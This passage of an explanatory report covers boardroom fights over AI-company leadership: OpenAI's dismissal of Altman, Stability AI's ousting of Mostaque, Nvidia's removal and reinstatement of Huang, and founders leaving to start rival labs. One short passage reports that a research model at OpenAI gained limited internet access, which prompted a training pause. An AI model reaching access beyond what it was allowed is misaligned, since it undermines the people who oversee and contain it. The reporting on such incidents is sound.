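Independent directors still need information that doesn't come through the chief executive. The hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, both adopted in March 2024, should help. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models before release and can require fixes or delays, should help too. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 but had left by September. Kolter is now the chair.

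Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the board will accept a critic. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and the old board had considered him, among other safety experts, in 2023. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This was a much stronger criticism than the one for which Altman had wanted Toner off the board. Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

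The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano had also joined the safety committee. But he and Kolter attend the company's own board meetings only as observers, so the two directors who know most about AI safety have no vote there.

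## Whether the OpenAI board was right to dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI's directors clearly had the authority to dismiss Altman. Their grounds would probably have justified replacing him if a short inquiry had confirmed them, but they didn't hold one. They carried out the dismissal badly, and whether the result was bad depends on what would have happened otherwise. People who argue about whether the board was right often don't separate these issues.

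### Authority

Almost nobody disputes the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale accepted it in its review, and the investors had agreed to the nonprofit's control when they put in their money. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* points out that one contract advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

A more serious objection is that the board's power was legal but not legitimate. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas called it alarming that a company, and indirectly everyone else, was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only vaguely. The public, unlike the investors, had never agreed to this. But the public had never agreed to Altman's power over which models to release either, and he was only one person. The objection is a good reason to make boards more accountable, but it does little to justify leaving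 a chief executive in place.

### The case for dismissing him

The argument for the board has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The directors could oversee OpenAI only if the chief executive gave them truthful information.
2. By November 2023, they had good reason to think that Altman was not doing so.
3. Milder remedies had failed or would have failed.
4. They were therefore justified in dismissing him.

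The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that dismissing Altman would do less harm than leaving OpenAI with a board that couldn't oversee it.

Critics of the first premise say that all boards work with incomplete information, and that an omission is misconduct only if the directors had made clear what they wanted to know. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a skeptical review of her claims, makes this argument about ChatGPT. When some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, so Altman could reasonably have thought the release was too minor to need the board's attention. The directors complained afterward, though, so he had less excuse for later omissions.

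The first premise is also stronger at OpenAI than at most companies. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, in *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, argued during the crisis that people who love building AI will be too conflicted to stop when the mission requires it, so outsiders have to be able to stop them. Outsiders can't do that with false information. At the 2026 trial, Musk's expert witness David Schizer was asked to assume that Altman had falsely said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. The facts were assumed, but the principle is right, because the misled directors would have avoided an unsafe release only by luck.

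One objection to the second premise is that much of the evidence was secondhand. The skeptical review noted in 2024 that Toner was the only named person who said Altman had lied to get her off the board. It also gave some weight to Nadella's and the new directors' continued support for Altman. Both points are weaker now. McCauley, whom Altman had allegedly misquoted as wanting Toner gone, has since agreed under oath that the incident contributed to her decision. Nadella testified that nobody had given him a specific explanation, so his support is little indication of how strong the evidence was.

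The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that the misquotation alone obliged the board to fire Altman, unless the directors are lying about what happened. But they could also have been honestly mistaken. The Wall Street Journal's first account said only that Altman had left a "misleading perception" of a colleague's view, which might mean a lie or an overstated hint.

Some witnesses defended Altman at the trial. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest with him, and Taylor testified that Altman had volunteered a note about his conflicts of interest, according to EM360Tech. Their testimony doesn't contradict Murati's complaint that Altman told different people opposite things, because someone who does that may still be honest with many of them. The directors had good reason to distrust Altman, though they had not proved that he lied.

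The third premise is the weakest. Nobody has described the board giving Altman a formal warning with conditions and a deadline. The board's defenders can argue that informal remedies had failed. The directors had spent months trying to add a safety expert to the board. Mowshowitz, summarizing Keach Hagey's reporting, writes that after Murati criticized Altman's management, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, asking executives to report problems directly to the directors might not have worked either.

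The directors may also have felt they were running out of time because, as Gwern pointed out (quoted in Willison, 2023), removing Toner would have given Altman lasting control of the board.

The four directors who could dismiss Altman could also have used their votes to elect an ally to the board. If the 2016 rules still applied, electing a seventh director required the same four votes. They would then have had five votes out of seven, enough to keep a majority even if Altman won over Sutskever. They could then have warned Altman and enforced the warning. Electing someone over his objections would have revealed the alliance against him, but employees are much less likely to threaten to quit over a board seat than over the dismissal of their chief executive.

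### The case against

The case against the board rests on five complaints:

1. The directors did not check the evidence properly or hear Altman's answer to it.
2. They did not have outside lawyers investigate first.
3. They had no successor who was ready to defend the decision.
4. They did not explain it.
5. They endangered the mission they were supposed to protect.

A chief executive has no general right to a hearing, and Toner said Altman always had an innocent explanation anyway. But a hearing also helps directors avoid mistakes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him and had not thought to speak to the other people named in his memo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

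The directors might have been able to order a narrow inquiry before dismissing Altman, though they could hardly have kept one secret for the three months that WilmerHale's review took. Toner said they were already seriously discussing his dismissal in late October, about three weeks before they acted. In that time, outside lawyers could have compared board minutes with safety approvals and asked a few witnesses about the most serious allegations. The inquiry might have leaked, but the directors had kept their own discussions secret.

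The board's failure to prepare a successor is harder to excuse. Mowshowitz writes that the directors counted on Murati's support but didn't tell her why they had fired Altman. Robertson and Lopatto reported that she testified the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner blamed Murati for not defending the decision, but the directors had given her the job without making sure of her support.

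Protecting Murati as a source was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but not to withhold everything. McCauley later agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and only one of them, the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, is known to have come from Murati. The directors could have told the staff on Friday that Altman had released ChatGPT without informing the board, misreported a safety approval and misquoted a director. He would have disputed some of this, but employees would at least have had specific allegations to judge.

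The complaint about the mission is the most important because it challenges the unstated assumption in the case for dismissal. Toner had told the executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Levine thought this was right in principle. OpenAI's mission was to build artificial general intelligence only if it was safe, and if it isn't, "you delete the code and burn down the building". The board had to be willing to do this because the staff would not.

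The directors never claimed to have found an unsafe AI. They dismissed Altman because they said he had not been consistently candid with them, so they were not in a situation where destroying the company would serve its mission. Levine also doubted that destroying OpenAI would have prevented dangerous AI, since competitors would have hired the staff. He said that if he had to choose between the staff and the board, he would bet on the staff being right.

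Mowshowitz blames Altman for the danger to the company, arguing that OpenAI could easily have continued under someone else if Altman hadn't threatened to destroy it. That may be fair, but directors have to plan for how people will actually react, including those who react badly. Levine's summary of the problem, reported by Fortune (2023), was that the board had "all the governance rights" but the investors had the money.

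The law professor Katharina Pistor went further in *In AI, capital wins again* (2023), writing that a small nonprofit with a few well-intentioned directors "never stood a chance" against capital. If she is right, the dismissal would have been reversed however well the directors had prepared, and they should not have attempted it. But they never tried to persuade Microsoft beforehand, so the events of November 2023 don't show whether a better-prepared board would also have lost.

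### The secrecy dilemma

The board's secrecy is the hardest part of the case to judge. Altman often said publicly that the board's power to fire him was important, but Toner and Sutskever both believed he would stop any attempt he heard about. Sutskever had recently supported removing Toner, and he switched sides again within three days of the dismissal, so the directors' fear of losing one of their four votes was reasonable.

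But secrecy made the vote more likely to pass and the dismissal less likely to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 40% chance that all four directors would have held firm after warning Altman, and that a dismissal after a proper hearing would then have had a 50% chance of lasting. The open approach would have succeeded 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. A secret vote that was certain to pass would have been the better choice only if the resulting dismissal had more than a 20% chance of lasting.

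The directors probably thought the chance was much higher, because they didn't foresee the reaction. The calculation also favors the board by counting both kinds of failure as equally bad. Toner might have lost her seat if an open attempt had failed, but the failure of the secret one forced out three directors and nearly destroyed the company.

The directors could also have removed Altman and Brockman from the board without notice, as they did, but then put Altman on leave while lawyers tested the main allegations and heard his side. Only four directors would have remained, and any three would have been a majority, so Altman could not have got his job back by winning over Sutskever alone. The staff might still have revolted, but it is harder to organize a mass resignation over a review lasting a few weeks, especially if the people running it have promised to hear both sides.

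Once the dismissal was public, secrecy was no longer a reason to avoid hearing Altman. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the trial exhibits include texts in which he repeatedly pleaded to attend board meetings and the directors refused. They had no obligation to admit him, and they did talk to him about returning. But they had little to lose by holding a formal hearing that weekend, and it would have answered one of the staff's better complaints.

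### Who changed their mind

On the day of the dismissal, Sutskever said that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", according to Max Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. By Monday he feared for the company and wanted Altman back, though he has never withdrawn his accusations.

Toner and McCauley still defend the decision. In The Economist in 2024, they described it as an attempt to "salvage" OpenAI's system of self-regulation. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust Altman at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner said that Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT convinced her that he wasn't motivated to help the directors do their job.

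Altman told the jury that his dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Murati has not changed her position either. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that she said in June 2026, a few weeks after the verdict, that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned.

Outside commentators had mostly taken sides long before the trial. The journalist Kara Swisher called the directors "a clod of a board", while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, thought they were right to challenge Altman's honesty. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (2026), Marcus wrote that The New Yorker's investigation had significantly strengthened the case against trusting Altman. The newer evidence supports Marcus on the board's reasons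 for the dismissal, but the testimony about how the board handled it largely supports Swisher. Mowshowitz had already called the dismissal merited and its execution botched in 2025.

### What OpenAI's later conduct can show

Whether the directors acted reasonably depends on what they knew in November 2023. OpenAI's later conduct is evidence that they were right about Altman only where that conduct would have been less likely if they were wrong.

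In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control, and its AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified that she could have applied for other jobs at the company but saw none that would let her continue that work. She thought it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without the work. Mowshowitz wrote that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers had left, and called the departures a purge.

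These departures fit the view that Altman cared less about safety than he claimed. But the failed dismissal may itself have caused some of them, because it removed the directors whom safety researchers trusted most and left Altman stronger. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. If the dismissal contributed to the departures, they are weaker evidence that the board was right.

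OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests it has become more cautious. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

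Pausing training and shelving a model are expensive, and a company that cared only about growth would have resisted both. But by 2026 the models were far more capable and the board's safety committee could delay releases, so even a chief executive with little interest in safety might have agreed to stop after such an incident. The pauses are also weak evidence about the board's original complaint, since a chief executive can halt a dangerous project and still mislead the directors about other things.

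Evidence about openness inside the company is more relevant, but it is mixed. Murati testified that Altman still told people what they wanted to hear after his return, while Taylor found him forthcoming. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", and the researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company may have had good cause to dismiss the researchers, but if they are right about the effect, the directors will find it harder to learn about problems from anyone but management.

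### Whether the result was good

OpenAI survived and became much richer. At the trial, its lawyer Randall Jackson put the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job. Campbell's testimony suggests a different answer, that commercial products need enormous computing power but the mission may not. Even with that much money, the nonprofit can still fail in its mission if it no longer controls how its technology is developed.

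The dismissal also weakened the threat of firing that was supposed to restrain Altman. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that the board's right to fire him now meant very little in practice. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said the crisis had jeopardized OpenAI's attempt at more ethical governance, according to Fortune's *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023).

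Doing nothing might not have turned out better, however. If Altman had removed Toner, he could have controlled the board and kept his own seat. Instead he spent almost four months off the board, answering to directors he had not picked by himself. The dismissal left the board with less power over Altman than the four directors wanted, but possibly more independent of him than if they had waited.

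## Investors against a founder and for one: Stability AI and Nvidia

OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran the company. Shareholders in Stability AI and Nvidia did, and some of them tried to change who was in charge. At Stability AI, they wanted the founder to leave, and he eventually did, even though he held most of the votes. At Nvidia, they wanted to bring back the founder, who had already left and held few votes, and he eventually returned.

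### Stability AI: most of the votes, but no money

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, ran Stability AI from London. The company became famous in August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run for free. Two months later it raised $101 million from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed Venture Partners, at a valuation of about $1 billion.

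Mostaque kept voting control, so the investors couldn't dismiss him or elect directors who would. When he resigned, he wrote on X that his shares gave him control of the board.

Stability AI gave away its best-known product, which made it popular with programmers but brought in little money. Forbes reported in 2024 that the company had expected to spend $99 million on computing power in 2023 and another $54 million on wages and other running costs, against revenue of $11 million. At that rate, a shortfall of $142 million a year, the $101 million it had raised would have lasted less than nine months. By that summer, according to Forbes, the company planned to underpay its July bill from Amazon's cloud service and skip the August bill of about $7 million.

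Investors also had reasons to doubt Mostaque personally. In June 2023, Forbes reported that he had exaggerated his qualifications and the company's partnerships, but he disputed this. In July, a co-founder, Cyrus Hodes, sued him, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling a 15% stake for $100. The company said the suit had no merit.

In October 2023, Coatue wrote to Stability AI calling for Mostaque's resignation, Bloomberg reported. It blamed his management for the departure of senior staff and the company's weak finances. Coatue's representative left the board, and Lightspeed gave up its observer seat. In Hirschman's terms, the investors had tried voice and were now moving toward exit, although they could only refuse to invest more, not recover the money they had already invested.

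Mostaque stayed for another five months. Bloomberg reported that the chipmaker Intel lent Stability AI about $50 million that autumn, and that the loan could later convert into shares. The loan covered about four months of losses at the company's 2023 rate.

The company was also losing the people who built its models. Ed Newton-Rex, who led its audio work, resigned in November 2023 to protest its use of copyrighted material for training. In March 2024, Forbes reported that Robin Rombach and other researchers behind the original Stable Diffusion had left too. Anyone could download the old models, so the company's value to a new investor depended largely on its ability to make better ones.

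On March 23, days after that report, Stability AI announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board. He said he was leaving to work on decentralized AI. He still had his votes, so formally nobody had forced him out. The Information reported in May that the company had lost more than $30 million in the first quarter on revenue of less than $5 million, and owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers and others.

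In June 2024, a group of investors rescued Stability AI with about $80 million and installed Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, became executive chairman. According to The Information, suppliers agreed to forgive about $100 million of debt and release the company from another $300 million in future commitments. The investors included Coatue and Lightspeed, which had both withdrawn under Mostaque and invested again after he left.

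Mostaque had enough votes to prevent his dismissal, but he couldn't use them to make anyone lend to Stability AI or work for it. Adam Neumann had been in the same position at WeWork, though SoftBank paid him a large sum for his control. No comparable payment to Mostaque is publicly known. By the time he left, Stability AI owed more than it could pay, so control of it was worth very little.

### Nvidia before the crisis

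Nvidia supplies most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it for 33 years. He owned about 3.5% of the shares, and each share carries one vote, so the board could dismiss him at any time and he could not outvote it.

In practice the board had long left him in charge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*, citing The New York Times, reported that its members had a combined 161 years of service. Two of them, Harvey Jones and Tench Coxe, had been directors for as long as Huang. The company had no compliance chief, and three of his relatives worked there. He had as many as 60 people reporting directly to him, and the board had never had a chair, according to Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*

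### From the inquiry to the reinstatement

On November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate reports that Jensen Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". The reports concerned his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect her of spying for China and are investigating whether Megaspeed illegally diverted restricted chips to Chinese companies. China denies the spying allegation. Jensen Huang admitted the affair and later said he doesn't believe she was a spy. The board said it had confidence in him and no reason to believe that Nvidia's secrets had been compromised.

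On Tuesday, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to run the inquiry. Stanciuc reported that Huang would not help choose the lawyers but would keep leading the company.

That plan lasted one day. On Wednesday, The New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with a senior executive who reported directly to him, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). The board accepted his resignation the same day, according to a company filing cited in *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

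Nvidia announced the resignation on Thursday, November 12. It thanked Huang and gave no reason for his departure. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Jones became the first chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

The Trump administration then disagreed publicly. On November 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a thorough cleanup at Nvidia. The next day, President Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). On November 17, Huang admitted to "serious mistakes" in his personal life and said he would be honored to come back if the board thought it best.

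The board refused that afternoon. At the start of Nvidia's earnings call, Jones said the directors had "unanimously accepted his resignation" and did not intend to reinstate him. Jones cited personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The next day he told employees that the board had also acted over a "lack of candor", according to *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026).

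On Sunday, November 22, the directors voted unanimously to take Huang back, and Nvidia announced the decision on Monday morning. He had been away for 11 days. The board said that after several meetings with him it was "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor", and that "senior levels" of the US government had given it information that made it confident he posed no national security risk. Jones remained chair, and the inquiry into Huang would continue.

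The table shows the main movements in Nvidia's share price. The figures come from The Straits Times, Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), Almazora's *Back by popular demand* (2026), and Parekh's *AI: Jensen 2.0, and the Kingmaker’s Kingmaker* (2026).

| Date | News | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Huang's resignation | Fell 12–14% at the opening, but only about 4% down by midday |
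| November 17 | Strong results, and the board's refusal to reinstate him | Rose 5.2% after hours |
| November 20 | Report that regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting | Fell 14%, to about $125.50 |
| November 23 | Huang's reinstatement | Rose 31%, to roughly $164 |

### Who changed the board's mind

Shareholders had the clearest legal claim to be heard because they elect the directors, but they can't easily do so in mid-November, and few seem to have campaigned. Almazora names two investment firms, Altimeter Capital and Atreides Management, that asked the board to keep Huang's return as an option. Methuselah Advisors, an advisory firm, accused the directors of putting "corporate virtue signaling" ahead of shareholders' interests.

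Most of the pressure from investors came through the share price. By November 20 the price was about 48% below its October 6 record, but much of the drop had little to do with Huang's departure. The shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, starting a month before the inquiry. They fell most sharply on news about the accounting and moved fairly little on his resignation.

The fall didn't threaten Nvidia's survival either. Stability AI needed its investors' money to pay its bills, whereas Nvidia had just reported about $116 billion in quarterly revenue, twice as much as a year earlier. The fall hurt the directors more. Jones and another long-serving director, Brooke Seawell, held shares worth a combined $1.86 billion in June, so every 10% fall from that level cost them about $186 million.

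The staff mattered less than at OpenAI. Almazora reported that a "Stand with Jensen" open letter had more than 206,000 signatures by November 23, including more than 10,000 from people who identified themselves as Nvidia employees. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, so those signers could be as much as a quarter of the workforce, though the organizers relied on signers' own statements about where they worked. The letter said the board had removed Huang "without meaningful due process" and asked for his reinstatement while the inquiry continued. But the signers made no organized threat to leave, and no company had offered them jobs.

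Other well-known signers included Elon Musk, whose companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips. But Martin reported that, before Huang resigned, at least one ordinary customer had put off a purchase because of the investigation.

Parekh, summarizing reports by The Information and Semafor, writes that Attorney General Todd Blanche told Trump the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang. Vice President JD Vance passed this on to the board, and Trump then called in to its Sunday meeting. Trump later told CNBC that he "convinced them."

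He may be exaggerating, since he had already said on November 16 that he would accept Huang's return, and the board still turned Huang down a day later. But a direct call from the president carries more weight than a remark to reporters, particularly at a company that needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China. The Justice Department's message also gave the directors a respectable but weak answer to the most alarming allegation. It was weak because a lack of evidence during an open investigation doesn't clear anyone.

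Trump also had his own interests. Parekh cites a CNBC report that his accounts had traded up to $97.5 million in Nvidia shares. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* that The New York Times found a dozen ties between his family and the company. The Information reported that officials told Trump in late 2025 that they believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that he took no action. So the president the board relied on for reassurance could also be embarrassed by a scandal at Nvidia.

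All of this would have mattered less if the board had had a successor. Kress was in some ways a better interim chief executive than Murati had been at OpenAI. She presented the results, spoke in support of the company's future and did not publicly campaign for her predecessor. But the directors had described her as temporary and were still searching, so investors who wanted to know who would run Nvidia had no answer except Huang. The directors also made little use of Kress and other senior executives, who, Bloomberg reported, learned of the reinstatement only at the last minute.

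The order of events suggests that Trump and the Justice Department decided the timing, and that the lack of a successor and the falling share price made the board willing to listen. The directors had said five days earlier that they wouldn't hurry, so without the government's message they would probably have waited at least until their lawyers reported.

### What makes a founder indispensable

A founder is indispensable when the board has no replacement that investors, staff and customers will accept, which depends on the alternatives as much as on the founder's talent. There may be no acceptable replacement because the founder is exceptional, because nobody else knows how to run the company, or because people believe that nobody else can. Although a board can do little about a founder's exceptional talent, it can prepare successors.

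Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value on the day Huang returned, which suggests that investors thought the company was worth almost a third more with him. This rough estimate is surely too high, because investors also learned from the announcement that the government was unlikely to treat him as a security risk, and some of the rise may simply have reversed Friday's fall. If only a third of the gain was due to Huang himself, he was still worth about $300 billion to shareholders. Investors valued founders far less in the study by Graham and colleagues.

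With 60 people reporting to Huang and no clear second-in-command, other Nvidia executives had little opportunity to show they could run the whole company. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, told Kahn that the board had failed to develop a succession plan. Huang had encouraged the idea that he was irreplaceable, saying in January, "There will never be one like me."

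Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, accepts that reinstating Huang may have been the least damaging option left, but blames the directors for letting that become true over the preceding years. This is fair, though 11 days are too few to know whether Kress or an outsider could have done the job. Nvidia's excellent results that month came from decisions made under Huang.

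Dismissals at other large companies support the same explanation. Tian and co-authors point out that Boeing, HP and McDonald's removed chief executives over relationships or related dishonesty and did not take them back. They argue from these cases that Nvidia's board was unusually weak. But Harry Stonecipher, Mark Hurd and Steve Easterbrook were hired managers who had neither founded their companies nor led them for 33 years, and those companies had replaced their leaders many times before.

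### The argument over the reversal

Umesh Ramakrishnan of the executive search firm Kingsley Gate told Kahn that the directors had publicly shown their incompetence by taking only six days to reverse the biggest decision they had ever made together. Sonnenfeld, who has studied boards for five decades, said he had never seen a weaker one. Parekh reported that the Wall Street Journal's editorial board condemned Trump's intervention as a bailout for investors.

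Kahl argues more specifically that the reasons for the two decisions don't match. On November 17 the board excluded Huang for breaching its code of conduct. Six days later it took him back because he was candid and not a security risk, but it never explained why the breach no longer mattered. Jones's complaint to employees about candor, made between the two decisions, does match the second announcement, but the directors have not said what Huang told them that restored their trust.

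The defenders mostly pointed to the decision's consequences. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said the board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders, who were clearly pleased. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, thought the company would be in more danger if Huang stayed away than if he returned. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar expected many investors to welcome Huang, but said the decision left open who could properly oversee Nvidia's main risks.

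Fried's argument works only if the share price reflects the harm that matters. Investors didn't know what the inquiry would find, so the directors can't judge from their enthusiasm whether it was safe to act before the inquiry ended. If Huang's conduct helped restricted chips reach the Chinese military, most of the damage would fall on people who own no Nvidia shares. The board had itself called national security "paramount" on November 8.

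Instead of either accepting Huang's resignation or keeping him in charge, the directors could have put him on leave on November 11, with Kress as acting chief executive, and promised a decision when the lawyers reported. Witnesses would not have had to discuss their current boss, and bringing him back later would not have been a reversal. The board made a further mistake on November 17 by announcing that he wouldn't return, because it turned out to need the option of bringing him back.

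Reinstatement also makes the inquiry less useful. In a New York Times interview that Kahl quotes, Columbia law professor Eric Talley said the directors had chosen to "roll the dice" on its results. If the findings are bad, the directors will have to remove Huang again after telling everyone they trusted him, and probably against the president's wishes. Like OpenAI's new directors during the WilmerHale review, the board now has a strong reason to hope the investigators find nothing serious.

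### Congress and the courts

On December 1, Huang spent 12 hours answering questions from House committees behind closed doors. According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), he said Nvidia had complied with export control laws and that he had not knowingly diverted chips to China. In his opening statement, which CBS News published, he also denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang.

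When members asked how much contact he had had with her, he repeatedly said he didn't know or couldn't remember. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, had hoped he would be "more transparent". Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" to the security risks. A witness in his position has good legal reasons to be careful, and the chairmen had been investigating Nvidia for some time. Still, his answers were awkward for directors who had vouched for his candor eight days earlier.

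A shareholder also filed a proposed class action on November 9, claiming that Nvidia had misled investors about the national security concerns, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. On November 18, Steve Schnipper filed a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The defendants include Huang, Kress and the directors, so several of the people who voted on Huang's return four days later were his co-defendants. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a suit, possibly the same one, that accuses Nvidia's leaders of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs. All of these allegations are untested.

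Before the resignation, Tian (2026) warned in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* that the directors might be liable in Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, for failing to supervise Huang. Such cases are hard to win because, as Kahl explains, directors are liable only if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or knowingly ignored its reports. Nvidia's lack of a compliance chief will help the plaintiffs, but it doesn't prove bad faith. The board has since created a committee on national security and export controls, and it is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee.

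### Nvidia and OpenAI compared

Many people blamed OpenAI's crisis on its nonprofit structure. Nvidia had no such structure, and its board still reversed itself.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Business controlled by a nonprofit | Ordinary listed company |
| Who elects the directors | The directors themselves | Shareholders |
| Chief executive's direct stake | None | About 3.5% |
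| How he left | Dismissed without warning | Resigned, reportedly under pressure |
| Reason given at first | Lack of candor, without details | None |
| Interim chief executive | Worked for his return | Did not publicly oppose the board |
| Staff | About 97% signed a threat to leave | More than 10,000 self-described employees signed an appeal |
| Most powerful outside supporter | Microsoft | President Trump |
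| Time away | Five days | 11 days |
| Directors afterward | Three of the four who dismissed him left | The board kept its seats |

So nonprofit control cannot fully explain what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI and Nvidia were both extremely successful, outsiders gave one man much of the credit, and neither board had a trusted permanent successor. Both boards also acted before they had an independent account of the facts to show anyone. Altman and Huang each had a supporter with something the company needed, which was computing power in Altman's case and the government's goodwill in Huang's. Mostaque had more votes than either of them but none of these advantages.

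The legal structure affected how the pressure worked. OpenAI's directors gave way only when staff threatened to leave, but Nvidia's directors gave way without such a threat. Nvidia's directors owed their duties to shareholders and held a lot of stock themselves, so a falling share price was both a legitimate concern and a personal one.

It also affected what the two boards gave up. Nvidia's directors could say, as Fried did, that they were serving the people they were supposed to serve. OpenAI's directors had a duty to a public mission, and most of them lost their seats trying to carry it out. The nonprofit structure let them hold out against investors for a weekend, but it gave them no more help than Nvidia's board had in finding another leader.

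## Founders who left to start rival labs, and the founders who then left those

At OpenAI, Stability AI and Nvidia, people fought over who would control an existing company. Someone who has lost such a fight, or expects to, can leave and start a competitor, which requires no board votes and lets the founder write the new company's rules. Former senior people at OpenAI founded four well-known rivals, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

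### What makes leaving feasible

An AI lab owns its code and trained models, but much of what it has learned is in its researchers' heads, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from breaking down. Researchers who leave can't legally take files with them, but they keep this knowledge.

California law makes that experience easy to use elsewhere. Since 1872, the state has refused to enforce nearly all noncompete agreements. A San Francisco lab can sue a former employee for stealing trade secrets, but it can't stop its chief scientist from opening a rival lab. British law is stricter on departing employees. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff in London to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

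Founders who leave also need rich backers, because their knowledge is of little use without computing power. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion about three months after its founding, with no product. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) called this the largest seed round ever in Silicon Valley. Investors in such companies are mostly betting on the founders, so losing one is especially damaging.

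### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders began planning a for-profit company to raise more money. Musk, then the largest donor, wanted to be its chief executive and own most of its shares. In an email that became an exhibit in his lawsuit, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

Sutskever and Brockman didn't believe Musk. In an email that September, they told him that the plan gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, and that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They also asked Altman in the email why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, so Sutskever's doubts about Altman began at least six years before the dismissal. Musk replied that they should either start something on their own or stay with the nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI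 until they promised to stay, because otherwise he would be paying for them to create a startup.

In early 2018, Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, but didn't mention the fight over control.

The emails are strong evidence of what Musk demanded, because the participants wrote them at the time and both sides have relied on them, but they are weaker evidence of his motives. Someone providing most of the money might reasonably expect to be in charge at first, and Musk may have meant it when he said his control would be temporary.

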